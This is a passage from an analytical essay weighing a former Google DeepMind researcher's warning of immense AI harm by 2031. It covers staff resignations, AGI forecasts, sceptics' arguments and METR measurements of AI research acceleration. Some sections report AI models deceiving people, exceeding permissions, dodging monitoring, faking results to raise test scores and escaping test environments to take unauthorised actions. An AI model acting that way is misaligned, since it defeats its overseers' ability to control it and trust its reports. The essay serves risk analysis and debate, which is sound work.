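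O'Callahan is making a moral judgment about risk, which doesn't require a precise forecast. If a company can't rule out a 5% chance of killing everyone, it may be irresponsible to proceed even though the most likely result is that nobody dies. His reasoning would hold even if the risk were much lower than Engels seems to think.

Ten months earlier O'Callahan had decided to stay. In *AI And Jesus In Late 2025*, a post on his blog, he already predicted that AI would "most likely be disastrous for humanity", but said that his own work was far removed from improving AI's abilities and would probably only add capacity over a relatively long period. By July 2026 he had signed *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter from AI company employees, and he wrote in *Eyes Above The Waves* (2026) that he signed because he agreed with it. He resigned that September.

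### Alex Turner and the Pentagon contract

Alex Turner, an alignment researcher and a co-author of the April 2025 paper, left Google DeepMind on 9 June 2026 over a contract that lets the US military use Google's AI, rather than over a forecast. Google had signed the contract in April, and several employees said publicly that they had resigned because of it, according to Axios' *Google's AI leadership shuffle* (2026).

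In *I tried to stop Google DeepMind's Pentagon deal. Then I quit*, Turner describes trying to add limits on autonomous weapons and mass surveillance to the contract. He sent Hassabis a 25-page proposal with draft clauses and ways to oversee them, and Hassabis passed it to senior policy staff. Relatively junior staff reviewed it, but the senior staff never replied. Turner learned of the deal from a group chat at 11:45 p.m. He reports that its restrictions were said to be even weaker than those in OpenAI's contract.

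Turner's essay is about broken promises, so he does not belong among the people who left because they expect an AI catastrophe. Hassabis and other senior staff pledged in 2018 not to support lethal autonomous weapons, but Google removed its ban on weapons work from its AI principles in February 2025.

But the essay does bear on whether the lab's defences will work, because they only help if the company uses them even when that is expensive. The April 2025 paper can recommend that developers hold back a model that fails its safety review, but someone at Google then has to delay a product while competitors release theirs. Turner concludes from the Pentagon deal that society can't rely on ethically motivated insiders to stand firm, and needs binding contracts, independent auditors and eventually laws.

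I think this is relevant but not very strong evidence. Google had little commercial reason to restrict what a large customer could do, but plenty of reason to avoid losing control of its own systems, which could damage the company as well as everyone else. A company that gives way to a customer might still act to prevent a loss of control. On the other hand, a loss of control would look unlikely until it happened, while the drawbacks of a delay would be obvious immediately.

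Google DeepMind is under commercial pressure. Demis Hassabis, the co-founder who speaks most often about getting AGI right, gave up the day-to-day running of the lab in August 2026 to become its chair. He now advises the people who build Gemini but no longer manages them, and Koray Kavukcuoglu runs the lab. Google's Gemini 3.5 Pro model was months behind schedule, and Axios' *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis is stepping aside* reports that some people at the company partly blamed low morale. Kavukcuoglu told staff that the mission to build AI responsibly had not changed, but also that "we must operate with absolute intention and velocity". In the same set of announcements, *The next chapter of our AI momentum*, by Hassabis and Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, praised the lab's progress. Pichai told staff that they had to keep moving fast. Hassabis called this a pivotal moment in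 human history and said AGI felt "close at hand".

### How Google responded

Google declined to comment when Business Insider asked about O'Callahan's resignation, 凤凰网科技 reports. Legg told the Financial Times in September that AI's capabilities must not advance faster than safety controls. In the remarks that Constantin reports, he was responding to Dario Amodei's call for slower releases, which he called "worth considering", and not to Engels or Chughtai.

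The DeepMind Institute launched two days after Chughtai's post. Google probably began planning it before the post, since a platform with three senior directors and a managing editor would take more than two days to arrange. Its launch essay identifies loss of control, the subject of the resignations, as a concern, but doesn't argue that Engels is wrong.

### What an AGI date implies about harm

The table lists the main forecasts and warnings from current and former staff. The event column matters most, because only a few rows are about bad outcomes.

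| Person | Event | Horizon | Probability | Date stated |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Josh Engels | Immense harm from AI | Five years | Frighteningly high | September 2026 |
| Bilal Chughtai | AI kills everyone | None given | It "has the potential" | September 2026 |
| Robert O'Callahan | Superintelligence catastrophe | None given | Real, but below 100% | September 2026 |
| Shane Legg | Minimal AGI | Before 2028 | Over 50%, provisionally 65% | November 2026 |
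| Shane Legg | Full AGI | Within a decade | None given | December 2025 |
| Demis Hassabis | AGI with the full range of human abilities | Two to three years | Expected, no figure | October 2026 |
| Demis Hassabis | A serious security incident | About two years | Expected unless safety standards rise | October 2026 |
| Rohin Shah and co-authors | AI at the level of the top 1% of skilled adults | By 2030 | Plausible | April 2025 |

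Of the statements from people still at the lab, Hassabis's warning about a security incident comes closest to a dated forecast of harm. He reportedly gave it at a summit in Dublin, but Kanchwala took it from another outlet, Trending Topics, so the exact wording is uncertain. A serious security incident could also fall well short of the immense harm Engels warns of.

The other forecasts by Legg and Hassabis in the table are about abilities. To evaluate Engels's claim, you also need the chance that AGI causes immense harm once it exists. Suppose two researchers both give a 90% chance of AGI by the end of 2029. If it arrives by then, one thinks there is a 1% chance that it causes immense harm by September 2031, and the other thinks there is a 20% chance. Ignoring harm from weaker systems, their overall estimates are 0.9% and 18%. Their agreement about the timeline gives us no reason to believe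 one estimate over the other.

Their agreement makes it hard to dismiss Engels's five-year timeline as the fantasy of a disgruntled former employee, since the chair of the lab he left expects AGI sooner than that. The harm he warns of might still be avoided if the defences work.

Legg and Hassabis both think disaster is possible. In May 2023 they signed a one-sentence statement that put the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war as a global priority. Hassabis told the podcaster Lex Fridman in July 2025 that he had no precise figure for the chance of catastrophe, but that it was above zero and probably not negligible. In a 2011 written interview on the forum LessWrong, Legg put the chance that badly built AI would cause human extinction within about a year of human-level AI at "Maybe 5%, maybe 50%", and added that he didn't think anybody had a good estimate.

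That answer is 15 years old and assumes developers do a bad job. If Legg now thinks the risk is far lower, his reasons would be very useful to know, since he has seen the lab's safety work from the inside since the lab was founded.

Neither man's recent forecasts include a probability that the lab's defences will hold. Hassabis tends to be hopeful, and critics have complained that he gives too little support for his optimism. *demis hassabis on the new coming age*, a LessWrong post on an essay of his, quotes Aaron Scher, who wants governments to stop anyone from creating superintelligence. Scher agrees that the world needs more time, but calls Hassabis's optimism a "vibe" rather than a trustworthy basis for predictions. He borrows a comparison from the AI safety educator Rob Miles, that people would simply have died if an asteroid had been heading for Earth 200 years ago.

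The comparison rightly suggests that a problem humanity could eventually solve may still arrive too early. It's unfair in one respect, because people control the pace of AI development, unlike an asteroid's approach. Scher also objects that the standards body Hassabis proposed seems to focus on testing models before their public release, although much of the risk comes from models that companies use internally. The lab's 2025 framework covers some internal use, so Scher's objection applies more to the proposal for the industry than to Google's stated policy.

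The best source for the views of less prominent staff is an anecdotal account by O'Callahan, who spent three weeks in late 2025 visiting the lab's offices in several countries and asking colleagues about unemployment, human irrelevance and extinction. Most thought AGI was approaching quickly. He writes that they generally doubted it would be good for humanity overall, but felt it was inevitable and that their lab would probably handle it better than others. He didn't think he had met "a single person strongly confident" that they would avoid disasters and be glad they had built it.

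O'Callahan chose whom to talk to rather than conducting a survey, and he was openly worried himself, which may have encouraged people to agree with him. He was also asking about disasters in general, including mass unemployment. Not all of the bias is in that direction, though, because he had heard that some of the strongest critics had already left. And someone who sees a 90% chance of success, which is quite optimistic, might not claim to be "strongly confident".

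The most relaxed people Engels met were those who expected AGI to take a long time. If trust in the defences had reassured people, he should also have met colleagues who expected AGI soon and felt calm about it, but he doesn't report any. They may exist, and the researchers who build the defences would be most likely to know whether such calm was justified. Still, his account suggests that many staff were relying on having time. Since then, Hassabis has cut his own estimate to two or three years.

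People can hold these doubts without raising them in public. O'Callahan found that people talked readily once he asked, but nobody had brought the subject up first. Silence from those who stayed therefore doesn't show whether they agree with Engels. To rebut him, someone inside the lab would have to accept AGI by about 2029 and explain why immense harm by 2031 is still very unlikely. They would also need evidence that the controls work on models that are trying to defeat them. The April 2025 paper describes what such an argument, which it calls a safety case, would need to contain, but it doesn't supply one for AGI.

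## The case that immense harm within five years is unlikely

Some people who doubt that AI will cause immense harm by 2031 think powerful AI will spread too slowly to do that much damage by then. Others expect AI to take over AI research much later than Engels's warning requires, or think that researchers provoked most of the behaviour that alarms him. Most doubters don't base their case on the defences that Google DeepMind and its rivals are building.

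These sceptics usually accept more of Engels's view than their reputation suggests, and their arguments against him are mostly about how fast change will come. Williams (2026), in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, divides the belief in imminent superintelligence into claims about self-improvement, superintelligence and social transformation, and notes that each claim combines a direction of change with a speed.

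The main sceptics weren't responding to Engels, and some wrote before his post. If a prominent critic has since rebutted him by name, the rebuttal has received little attention.

### Slow adoption

Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, and Sayash Kapoor made the best-known case for slow change in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025. Their "normal" technologies include ones as important as electricity and the internet, and they expect AI to change the world only as fast as people and organisations can change. After researchers invent a method, companies have to turn it into products, and everyone else has to adopt the products and reorganise their work around them. Factory owners needed decades to get the full benefit of electricity, because they first had to rebuild their factories around electric motors.

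Adoption matters because an AI system with no authority over anything important has fewer ways to do harm. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a system has to perform well in minor jobs before anyone trusts it with major ones, and that a system that badly misreads its instructions would fail in the minor ones.

Companies have good reason to be cautious. Narayanan (2026), in *What will be left for us to work on?*, a keynote at a leading machine learning conference, reported that AI agents had become much more accurate in about two years, but their reliability had risen by only five to ten percentage points. His team measured how consistently agents performed and how well they coped with small changes, recognised their own failures and avoided irreversible damage. Two agents that complete 70% of their tasks would get the same score on the benchmarks the team examined, even if one succeeded at the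 same 70% every time and the other had a 30% chance of failing at any task. A company could give the first agent the tasks it always completes, but the second would be useless wherever mistakes are expensive.

Even a superintelligence would have to wait for slow physical processes. Narayanan's example is medicine, where clinical trials often take 10 to 15 years and thousands of patients. George Hotz, whose company, comma, makes driver-assistance hardware, makes a similar point from experience in *AI 2040 and the Cult of Intelligence* (geohot, 2026). A chip takes three months to make and a cheap shipment from China spends three weeks on a boat, and a smarter AI model doesn't make either faster. "You cannot take over the world with tokens," he writes, referring to the pieces of text that language models produce.

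This case doesn't require AI to stop improving. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) expect AI's abilities to keep growing quickly, but think human and organisational change will determine how quickly its effects are felt.

Narayanan and Kapoor can therefore agree with Engels that companies want self-improving AI and that nobody knows how to make it safe, but they deny that a self-improvement loop would quickly lead to catastrophe. Narayanan thinks a company could achieve some form of recursive self-improvement in the lab, but argues that humanlike AI, an AI-transformed economy and superintelligence wouldn't automatically follow. In the made-up example with a 5% overall risk, someone who agrees with him might lower the chance that a misaligned loop causes immense harm within five years from 25% to 2%, which would reduce the overall risk to 0.4%.

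But slow adoption only delays uses that need somebody's permission. A hospital can spend years deciding whether to let an AI system prescribe drugs, but a criminal who uses one to break into the hospital's network skips that process. Someone who uses AI to design a pathogen also skips the clinical trials that a new medicine needs. Hotz's point still applies somewhat to pathogens, since someone has to make and release them, but it applies much less to cyberattacks, because the target computers are already online. AI companies, where a self-improvement loop would start, also adopt their own models almost immediately.

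Paul Christiano, who once led alignment research at OpenAI and recently joined its board, argues in an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), that even a system trained entirely inside a data centre could have abilities that left people very little chance of controlling it. The blogger theahura (2026), in *AI is not a normal technology*, questions the human bottleneck, seeing no reason why AI should fall short of any human skill, including managing other AI systems. If that is right, AI could also speed up the organisational work that now holds it back. Kapoor and colleagues don't treat the bottlenecks as permanent either, and want to study whether drug testing, for example, could become faster.

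Narayanan also makes an exception for the event that Engels fears. He says in the keynote that his framework applies "unless and until there is some future discontinuity", and gives recursive self-improvement as an example. In a note from September 2026, he argues that people can stay in control if they check and understand AI's work at enough points. He expects them to keep that role even when AI can do every task that people can specify, because much of a job can't be specified. But he concedes that this arrangement could fail under "full" self-improvement, in which AI builds its successors in a closed loop, and he thinks regulators should target that process directly.

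So he and Engels largely agree about where the danger lies, but disagree about how close it is and how far-reaching its effects would be. The normal-technology argument is good evidence that AI won't transform the economy by 2031, but much weaker evidence that a few systems, or a few people using them, won't do immense harm.

### Ege Erdil's later date

Ege Erdil, who works at Google DeepMind, has a median date of 2040 for full automation, about nine years after Engels's window closes. He explained his view in November 2026 in a discussion with Daniel Kokotajlo that Patel hosted, *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026). Kokotajlo's AI Futures Project published *AI 2027*, a well-known scenario of rapid AI progress.

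Their main disagreement is about a "software-only singularity". In this scenario, a company has a fixed stock of chips and roughly fixed real-world data. Its AI systems find ways to use both more efficiently for AI research, which produces better systems, which find further improvements. If this loop runs long enough before it stops, the company might get ten years of progress in six months. Erdil thinks the evidence for this is too weak to make it likely. If he is right, AI will keep improving, but companies will have to keep adding chips and data.

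An invented research project shows why the loop might fizzle out. Suppose thinking and coding take up half of the project and experiments on computers take up the rest. AI that thinks and codes 100 times faster speeds up the whole project by a factor of

1 / (0.5 + 0.5/100) ≈ 2

because the experiments take as long as before. If experiments take up only a tenth of the project, the factor is about 9. A great deal therefore depends on how many experiments AI researchers would need, and whether they could learn more from each one.

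Small experiments may miss breakthroughs that help only at large scale. In *Bottlenecks to an Intelligence Explosion in a Data Centre* (2026), a podcast from the research group Forethought, James Tillman and Tom Davidson discuss examples such as the transformer, the network design behind today's language models. An AI researcher with a small experiment budget might test such an idea, see no benefit and drop it. Davidson, however, doubts that a shortage of data would stop a software explosion.

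Engels's five-year window requires a self-improvement loop to start well before September 2031, which conflicts with Erdil's forecast. But a median of 2040 leaves a lot of room for earlier dates, and Erdil gives the software-only singularity a 10–20% chance in the next three years. If the chance stays the same every year, that becomes 16–31% over five years. Replacing the made-up example's 50% chance that a loop starts in time with those figures gives an overall risk of 1.6–3.1%. This is lower than 5%, but still very high for an event that could kill millions of people.

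Erdil might put the example's other numbers lower too. He and Kokotajlo disagreed about how well future AI systems would treat people, and about how reassuring it is that today's models mostly seem nice. They also discussed whether misalignment would slow down self-improvement, which would weaken Engels's case. A model that fakes its results is a bad researcher, so a company would have to fix the fault before its research could speed up much. But this applies only to faults that hold research back and that people can notice. A flaw that raises test scores, like the disguised software repairs in the earlier reconstruction, would look like progress.

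Kokotajlo puts the chance of an explosion at more than 50%. Christiano gives a one-in-three chance that superintelligence able to overthrow the government could exist within a year if there is no slowdown. Erdil is far more sceptical than either, but he and Kokotajlo agreed that even Erdil's odds are high enough that society needs a plan.

Like Erdil, the futurist and novelist Ramez Naam, known for forecasting the fall in solar prices, doubts that an intelligence explosion is imminent, and he argues against one in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (Naam, 2026). The economics writer Noah Smith published that essay on his blog, but in *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*, Smith (2026) has since come to doubt that the AI safety debate should centre on explosions at all. That limits how reassuring Naam's and Erdil's arguments are, since immense harm doesn't require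 a self-improvement loop.

### Misbehaviour in tests, and AI as a defence

刘 raises a different objection in the Yicai article on Engels. When models deceive people, exceed their permissions or dodge monitoring, it is often in extreme situations that researchers have set up on purpose. In 刘's view, it doesn't follow that humanity faces extinction within a few years. 刘 is responding to Engels's claim that recent incidents show current systems aren't aligned enough for self-improvement.

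Selective attention to failures makes the objection stronger. If researchers try 10,000 scenarios and a model misbehaves in five, those five will get nearly all the attention, although the model behaved well in the other 99.95%. Researchers who do stress testing, which MATS lists among Engels's work at DeepMind, look for these failures and could easily come to think of misbehaviour as typical.

But Engels is worried about reliability, and rare failures matter when a system does a huge amount of work. If a company's agents carry out ten million tasks a day and fail dangerously at one in a million, the company has ten dangerous failures a day. Training can also put models in the kind of situation that a stress test imitates, where breaking a rule earns a higher score. Moody dislikes the word "rogue" because it makes agents sound human, but still counts three major incidents in which agents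 escaped their closed test environments and took unauthorised actions.

One argument against Engels's fear that safety will fall behind is that stronger AI will also strengthen defences. 刘 reports that supporters of faster development expect better models to help researchers build better safety tools, and fear that early limits would give an advantage to less careful competitors. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that in cybersecurity, programs that find vulnerabilities tend to favour defenders, who can fix their code before anyone attacks it. Kapoor and colleagues want society to invest in resilience as well as alignment, because they expect very capable models to be widely available whatever the leading labs do.

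The argument about defences fits badly with the one about slow adoption, because an organisation that takes years to adopt AI will probably take years to adopt AI-based defences too. A model might find 1,000 security flaws in hospital software in an afternoon, but the hospitals could need months to install the patches, and an attacker with a similar model could exploit the flaws at once. To show that defenders will win, a sceptic has to explain why they would move faster than everyone else.

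Alignment research has a similar problem. Christiano thinks that better grading of models' work will help for the next few generations of models, but that no single current approach has a better than even chance of keeping a superintelligence under control. The plan is largely to hope that AI systems find a solution during the intelligence explosion. They might, but that possibility is little reason to think immense harm is unlikely.

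### How the sceptics' forecasts have fared

Events in 2026 have undercut claims that powerful AI was far away or that AI couldn't do some particular thing, but predictions that its effects would be slow have held up better.

Patel has changed his view most clearly. Earlier in 2026 he would have said that superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, Patel (2026) now expects it by 2030, partly because AI improved so quickly in fields where a computer can check the answers. Erdil has also shortened his forecast. Patel's earlier interview with Erdil and his business partner, Tamay Besiroglu, opens with a section headed "AGI will take another 3 decades". Erdil's median for full automation is now 14 years away, although the two forecasts may not describe exactly the same event.

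In his July keynote, Narayanan said that language models seemed nowhere near the great "Eureka moments" of science, though he called his explanations for this hypotheses. By the end of the autumn, AI had solved some of the most famous open problems in mathematics. This weakens his claim about Eureka moments but is consistent with his narrower claim that AI does much better when someone can check its answers, since a mathematical proof is about as checkable as any work can be.

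| Sceptical claim | Made by | Position in December 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AGI is three decades away | Erdil and Besiroglu | Erdil's median for full automation is 2040 |
| Superintelligence is at least most of a decade away | Patel | Patel has abandoned it |
| AI is nowhere near great scientific creativity | Narayanan | Overtaken in mathematics |
| AI does best at work that people can check | Narayanan | Still stands |
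| Agents can't yet do open-ended AI research | Kapoor and colleagues | Stands for the models they tested |
| AI that writes almost all code won't make software engineers obsolete | Narayanan | Still stands |
| AI will take decades to transform the economy | Narayanan and Kapoor | Too early to judge |

The claim about open-ended research matters most for Engels's warning and is probably the most fragile. Kapoor and colleagues base it on a test in which expert reviewers clearly rejected papers written by AI agents, and they plan to repeat the test as models improve.

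Even Patel (2026), in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, agrees with the sceptics on some points. A reader who used AI at work every day objected that he saw nothing like what Patel described. Patel answered that he too had long argued that models' limited ability to learn makes them less productive. He called it naive to look at a system like GPT-6 and assume that it can already automate all white-collar work.

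### Whether the warnings are marketing

Some critics question the motives of people who warn about AI, for example by arguing that talk of dangerously powerful AI is advertising. Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, discusses claims about self-improving AI alongside Anthropic's plan to sell shares to the public at a valuation of $1.4 trillion. He also says METR has close ties to the industry it monitors. He writes that Anthropic commissioned a METR report on how much AI had sped up Anthropic's own progress, and redacted the evidence that METR found most useful.

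The other version is that companies want regulatory capture, meaning rules that serve the industry's leaders instead of the public. If a safety law costs $20 million a year to obey, a giant company can easily afford it, but a small competitor would go out of business. David Sacks, then the White House's adviser on AI, accused Anthropic in October 2025 of pursuing this strategy through "fear-mongering".

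Critics often add that companies that believed their own warnings would stop building the technology. According to 刘, Jacob Coxon answers that many people at OpenAI haven't really absorbed the danger, while people at Anthropic understand it but believe they have to win the race because others would be less responsible. That reasoning may be poor, but people who are sincerely afraid could still act on it.

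A bad motive is a reason to trust a speaker less, but it doesn't make the speaker's premises false. Anyone can compare Engels's account of what AI companies want with the companies' published plans and look up the incidents he cites. His motives matter more for claims outsiders can't check, such as his judgment that the chance of harm is "frighteningly high" or his remark that there are no adults in the room.

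The marketing charge also can't explain why people outside the companies make the same argument. According to *The window for action may close* (Stan, 2026), Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of modern AI, joined scientists from OpenAI and Anthropic in September 2026 to warn that automated AI research could set off an intelligence explosion.

The marketing charge fits Engels badly, given the two offers he refused. One came from Anthropic a few months before its share sale and would probably have included valuable stock. The charge of regulatory capture fits his new position a little better, because METR would gain influence from rules that require outside evaluation. On the weekend of Engels's post, Dario Amodei proposed giving independent evaluators access to frontier models, and IT之家 reports that Anthropic has promised them permanent access equal to its own staff's. But Engels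 also wants the whole industry to slow down, and says he was worried long before he took the job. If his judgment is biased, this is more likely because people who fear AI tend to go into AI safety, where most of their colleagues fear it too.

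## Whether AI will be improving AI within five years

Engels's date depends on how soon AI takes over AI research. In the made-up example, lowering the chance that a self-improvement loop starts in time from 50% to 10% cuts the overall risk from 5% to 1%. Measurements from 2026 support the higher figure. AI already speeds up research at leading companies, and on current trends it will manage some year-long software projects before September 2031. It is much less clear whether AI can do every part of research, or whether progress would keep accelerating without a growing supply of chips.

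### How METR measures progress

METR's best-known measure is the time horizon, the length of task that a model completes in half of its attempts. Its researchers time skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, then give models the same tasks and fit a curve showing how the success rate falls as tasks get longer. If the curve crosses 50% at tasks that take people an hour, the model's time horizon is one hour, even if the model needs only five minutes.

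Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) introduced the measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*. They timed people with relevant expertise on two existing collections of programming and machine learning problems, and on 66 shorter tasks of their own. The best models then had a time horizon of about an hour.

Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that by November 2026, public models had reached time horizons of up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks with checkable answers. They estimate that time horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months. Going from one hour to 27 in 20 months means a slightly slower doubling, every 4.2 months, but the two figures come from different sets of tasks. Models also usually match or beat the skilled people METR tested on its coding and optimisation tasks.

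Growth used to be slower. METR (2026) put the doubling time for 2019–2025 at around seven months. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had already noticed it shortening, estimating about 185 days for 2024 and 135 days for 2025 in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025). The latest estimate is about 110 days.

The doubling time is more reliable than the 27 hours. For its January update, METR had timed people on only five of its 31 tasks longer than eight hours and had estimated how long the rest would take. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, reanalysed the data to allow for uncertainty in these times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, but a plausible systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, which would turn 27 hours into 12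 or 62.

ErnestScribbler couldn't test whether METR had used more skilled people on the harder tasks. More skilled people finish sooner, so those tasks would look shorter than they are, which could also distort the doubling time.

Multiplying task length by the same factor doesn't always add the same difficulty for AI, either. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found, across 228 tasks and 26 AI models, that two-minute tasks were nearly as hard for AI as 30-minute ones. Getting from three minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than getting from 30 minutes to five hours. Some of the early growth in the length of tasks AI could complete thus required little improvement in ability. This is less of a problem for the recent growth, because among longer tasks, difficulty does rise steadily with length.

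The bigger worry is that METR's main tasks leave out judgements a computer cannot score, such as which research question is worth asking. METR tried to test this kind of judgement by asking models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Kinniment and colleagues do see improvement on tasks that are hard to score, but not yet at the level of the coding results.

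The research group Epoch AI found a similar pattern in other data. The recent acceleration is concentrated in programming and mathematics, where developers can check answers automatically and reward a model thousands of times for correct ones. Training a model this way to choose research directions would be slow and expensive, because a choice may take a year to prove good or bad.

### What agents do at OpenAI

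METR's test tasks are tidier than most work inside a company, so it helps to compare them with work at OpenAI, which measured its own use of agents in *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (September 2026) and *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026).

In October 2026, OpenAI's agents working without human help completed an estimated 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks that would take a person four to eight hours, the estimate rose from 13% to 35%, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026).

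Agents were more successful in October on tasks of four to eight hours than they had been in March on tasks half as long. The task length they could handle at a given success rate had therefore more than doubled in seven months, which broadly supports METR's finding of rapid growth. Part of the rise may have come from researchers learning which tasks to give agents.

However, performance is far lower than on METR's tasks. OpenAI's agents failed at slightly more than half of the two-to-four-hour tasks, while the best public models succeed half the time on METR tasks of up to 27 hours.

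Success also varied by type of work. Agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25% of those that involved writing the code that serves models to users. Udinmwen (2026) notes in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that OpenAI still describes people as central to AI development. Researchers still have to decide what to train, even if an agent monitors the run overnight.

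The September report gives more detail on what people still do. Over the previous six months, people stepped in at least once in more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that agents completed successfully. Most of the agents' work was in areas such as coding, technical help and monitoring, and very little of their output was high-level planning. One team stopped holding office hours for researchers with technical problems after attendance fell.

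OpenAI's researchers clearly find agents useful. The median researcher used about $600 of AI a day at list prices in mid-August, and $2,400 by the November report. But spending is a poor measure of progress, because a researcher can run 20 agents on a bad idea.

OpenAI says it has already built an "automated research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. It aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. That system would also work under human supervision, so OpenAI could meet its target without AI improving AI on its own. Still, meeting the target on time would leave three and a half years of Engels's five-year window for the remaining steps.

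In its September report, published six days before Engels's post, OpenAI admits that it doesn't yet know how to get safely to full recursive self-improvement and that it can't assume alignment will keep pace. Engels, who turned down OpenAI among other companies, says much the same on both points.

### From 27 hours to a year

A full-time work-year is about 2,000 hours. The number of doublings needed to get there from 27 hours is

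log₂(2,000 / 27) ≈ 6.2

If each doubling takes 3.6 months, the doublings would take about 22 months in total and finish in autumn 2028. At the older pace of seven months each, they would take about 43 months and finish in mid-2030. Both dates fall before Engels's five-year window ends in September 2031. Each doubling would have to take more than nine months for them to finish after that.

But succeeding half the time is a low standard. If a company gave a model five projects that each took a year and depended on the one before, and the model had a 50% chance of succeeding at each, all five would succeed only about 3% of the time. People would also have to work out which projects had failed, and a subtle mistake in a year's work could take weeks to find.

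Ramez Naam, who doubts that an intelligence explosion is imminent, uses a stricter standard in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026). He estimates the length of task that agents at OpenAI and Google complete 80% of the time in real work. His figures imply about 12 minutes for OpenAI and nine for Google. He finds that projections based on METR's data for the same models are 33 times higher than OpenAI's figure and 41 times higher than Google's.

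Going from 12 minutes to 2,000 hours takes about 13.3 doublings. The table shows when AI would reach 2,000 hours from each starting point if the pace held.

| Starting point in autumn 2026 | Doubling every 3.6 months | Doubling every 7 months |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 27 hours at 50% success, on METR's tasks | Autumn 2028 | Mid-2030 |
| 12 minutes at 80% success, on OpenAI's own work | Late 2030 | Mid-2034 |

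Three of the four dates fall inside Engels's window, but Naam wouldn't accept the fast pace for the second row. He finds that OpenAI's 80% horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than it would have on METR's trend.

Naam also discusses objections to his comparison, including that Anthropic might be far ahead of OpenAI and Google and that some of the tasks might be impossible. The second objection matters a lot at an 80% success threshold, because if one in four of the jobs that researchers hand over were impossible, even a perfect agent would succeed only 75% of the time. The 12-minute figure therefore reflects both the agents' weaknesses and the messiness of real work. An AI system that took over research would still have to deal with that messiness, including recognising which jobs are impossible.

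Forecasters have struggled to judge this trend even a few months ahead. In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, a researcher who now works at METR, predicted a time horizon of 24 hours by the end of the year. By March, METR had estimated about 12 hours for a new Claude model, with an uncertainty range of 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra (2026) then called her forecast much too conservative in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*. But the 27 hours reported in November are close to her original forecast. METR had changed its tasks by then, so she can't score the forecast exactly, but the episode is a good reason not to revise a five-year trend after one impressive model.

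### Faster research at Anthropic

Time horizons measure what models can do, but whether models speed up AI research matters more for Engels's argument. The most direct evidence comes from Anthropic, where METR had unusually deep access to internal data for *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

METR concluded that AI capabilities at Anthropic were improving about twice as fast as before October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI's own contribution probably explained most of the increase. Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that this surprised many people. Greenblatt, for instance, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year.

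Outsiders can't check much of this because Anthropic redacted some of the evidence, saying it wanted to avoid helping competitors. METR says much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. METR was free to publish its main conclusions, so they are stronger evidence than a company's own announcement. But METR now employs both Engels and Cotra, so its assessment and their warnings aren't fully independent evidence.

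If the central estimate is right, AI is already improving AI in the ordinary sense of the phrase. It is not yet clear whether this will become a loop that can run without people.

### What would keep the loop going

The loop of AI improving AI sustains itself if each improvement speeds up research enough for the next to arrive at least as quickly as the last. Faster research alone doesn't guarantee this, because the next improvement may be harder to find.

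Suppose AI's usefulness in research takes a year to double, with the number of chips and people fixed. If each later doubling takes 30% less time than the one before, five doublings take about 2.8 years. If each takes 30% more time, five doublings take about nine years. An outsider who saw only the first year could easily mistake one case for the other.

In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), Cotra estimates how much AI must already be helping Anthropic's researchers if overall progress has doubled in speed. If better methods and larger training runs each used to supply half of the progress, and only the methods have sped up, then the methods must be improving three times as fast as before, because 3 × ½ + ½ = 2.

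Finding better methods takes both researchers' work and chips for experiments. Cotra uses a simple formula in which the two matter equally:

pace of discovery ∝ √(research labour × computing power)

With the same number of chips, tripling the pace takes nine times as much labour. Allowing for uncertainty, Cotra gets a range of four to nine times. She then raises her estimate to about ten, because researchers use up the easy ideas first and need more labour to maintain the new pace. Anthropic's staff informally estimate that AI helps them by a factor of about 12. The two estimates are surprisingly close, but Cotra calls hers very uncertain, and people often misjudge how much a tool speeds them up.

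The square root limits how much a company can speed up discovery with software alone. A hundred times as much AI labour makes discovery only ten times faster, and less than that once good ideas become harder to find. But AI labour can grow much faster than a human workforce. Cotra warns that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year.

Computing power may be the tightest limit. If a lab's computing power for experiments doubled every year, its pace of discovery would rise by about 41% a year under the square-root formula, before accounting for ideas becoming harder to find. If computing power grew only 1.3-fold a year, the pace would rise by about 14%.

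If the lab's computing power doubled every year, it would have 16 times as much after four years. That would take enormous amounts of money and electricity, so growth may well slow within Engels's five-year window. A company could therefore have plenty of AI researchers in 2029 but too few chips to test their ideas.

Some experiments are also slow no matter how many chips a company has. If researchers could learn only from three-month training runs, each designed after the last had finished, they could complete just 19 between November 2026 and September 2031. AI might help them learn more from each run, or find a small experiment that predicts the result of a large one. This is one of the main points behind Erdil's doubts about a software-only explosion.

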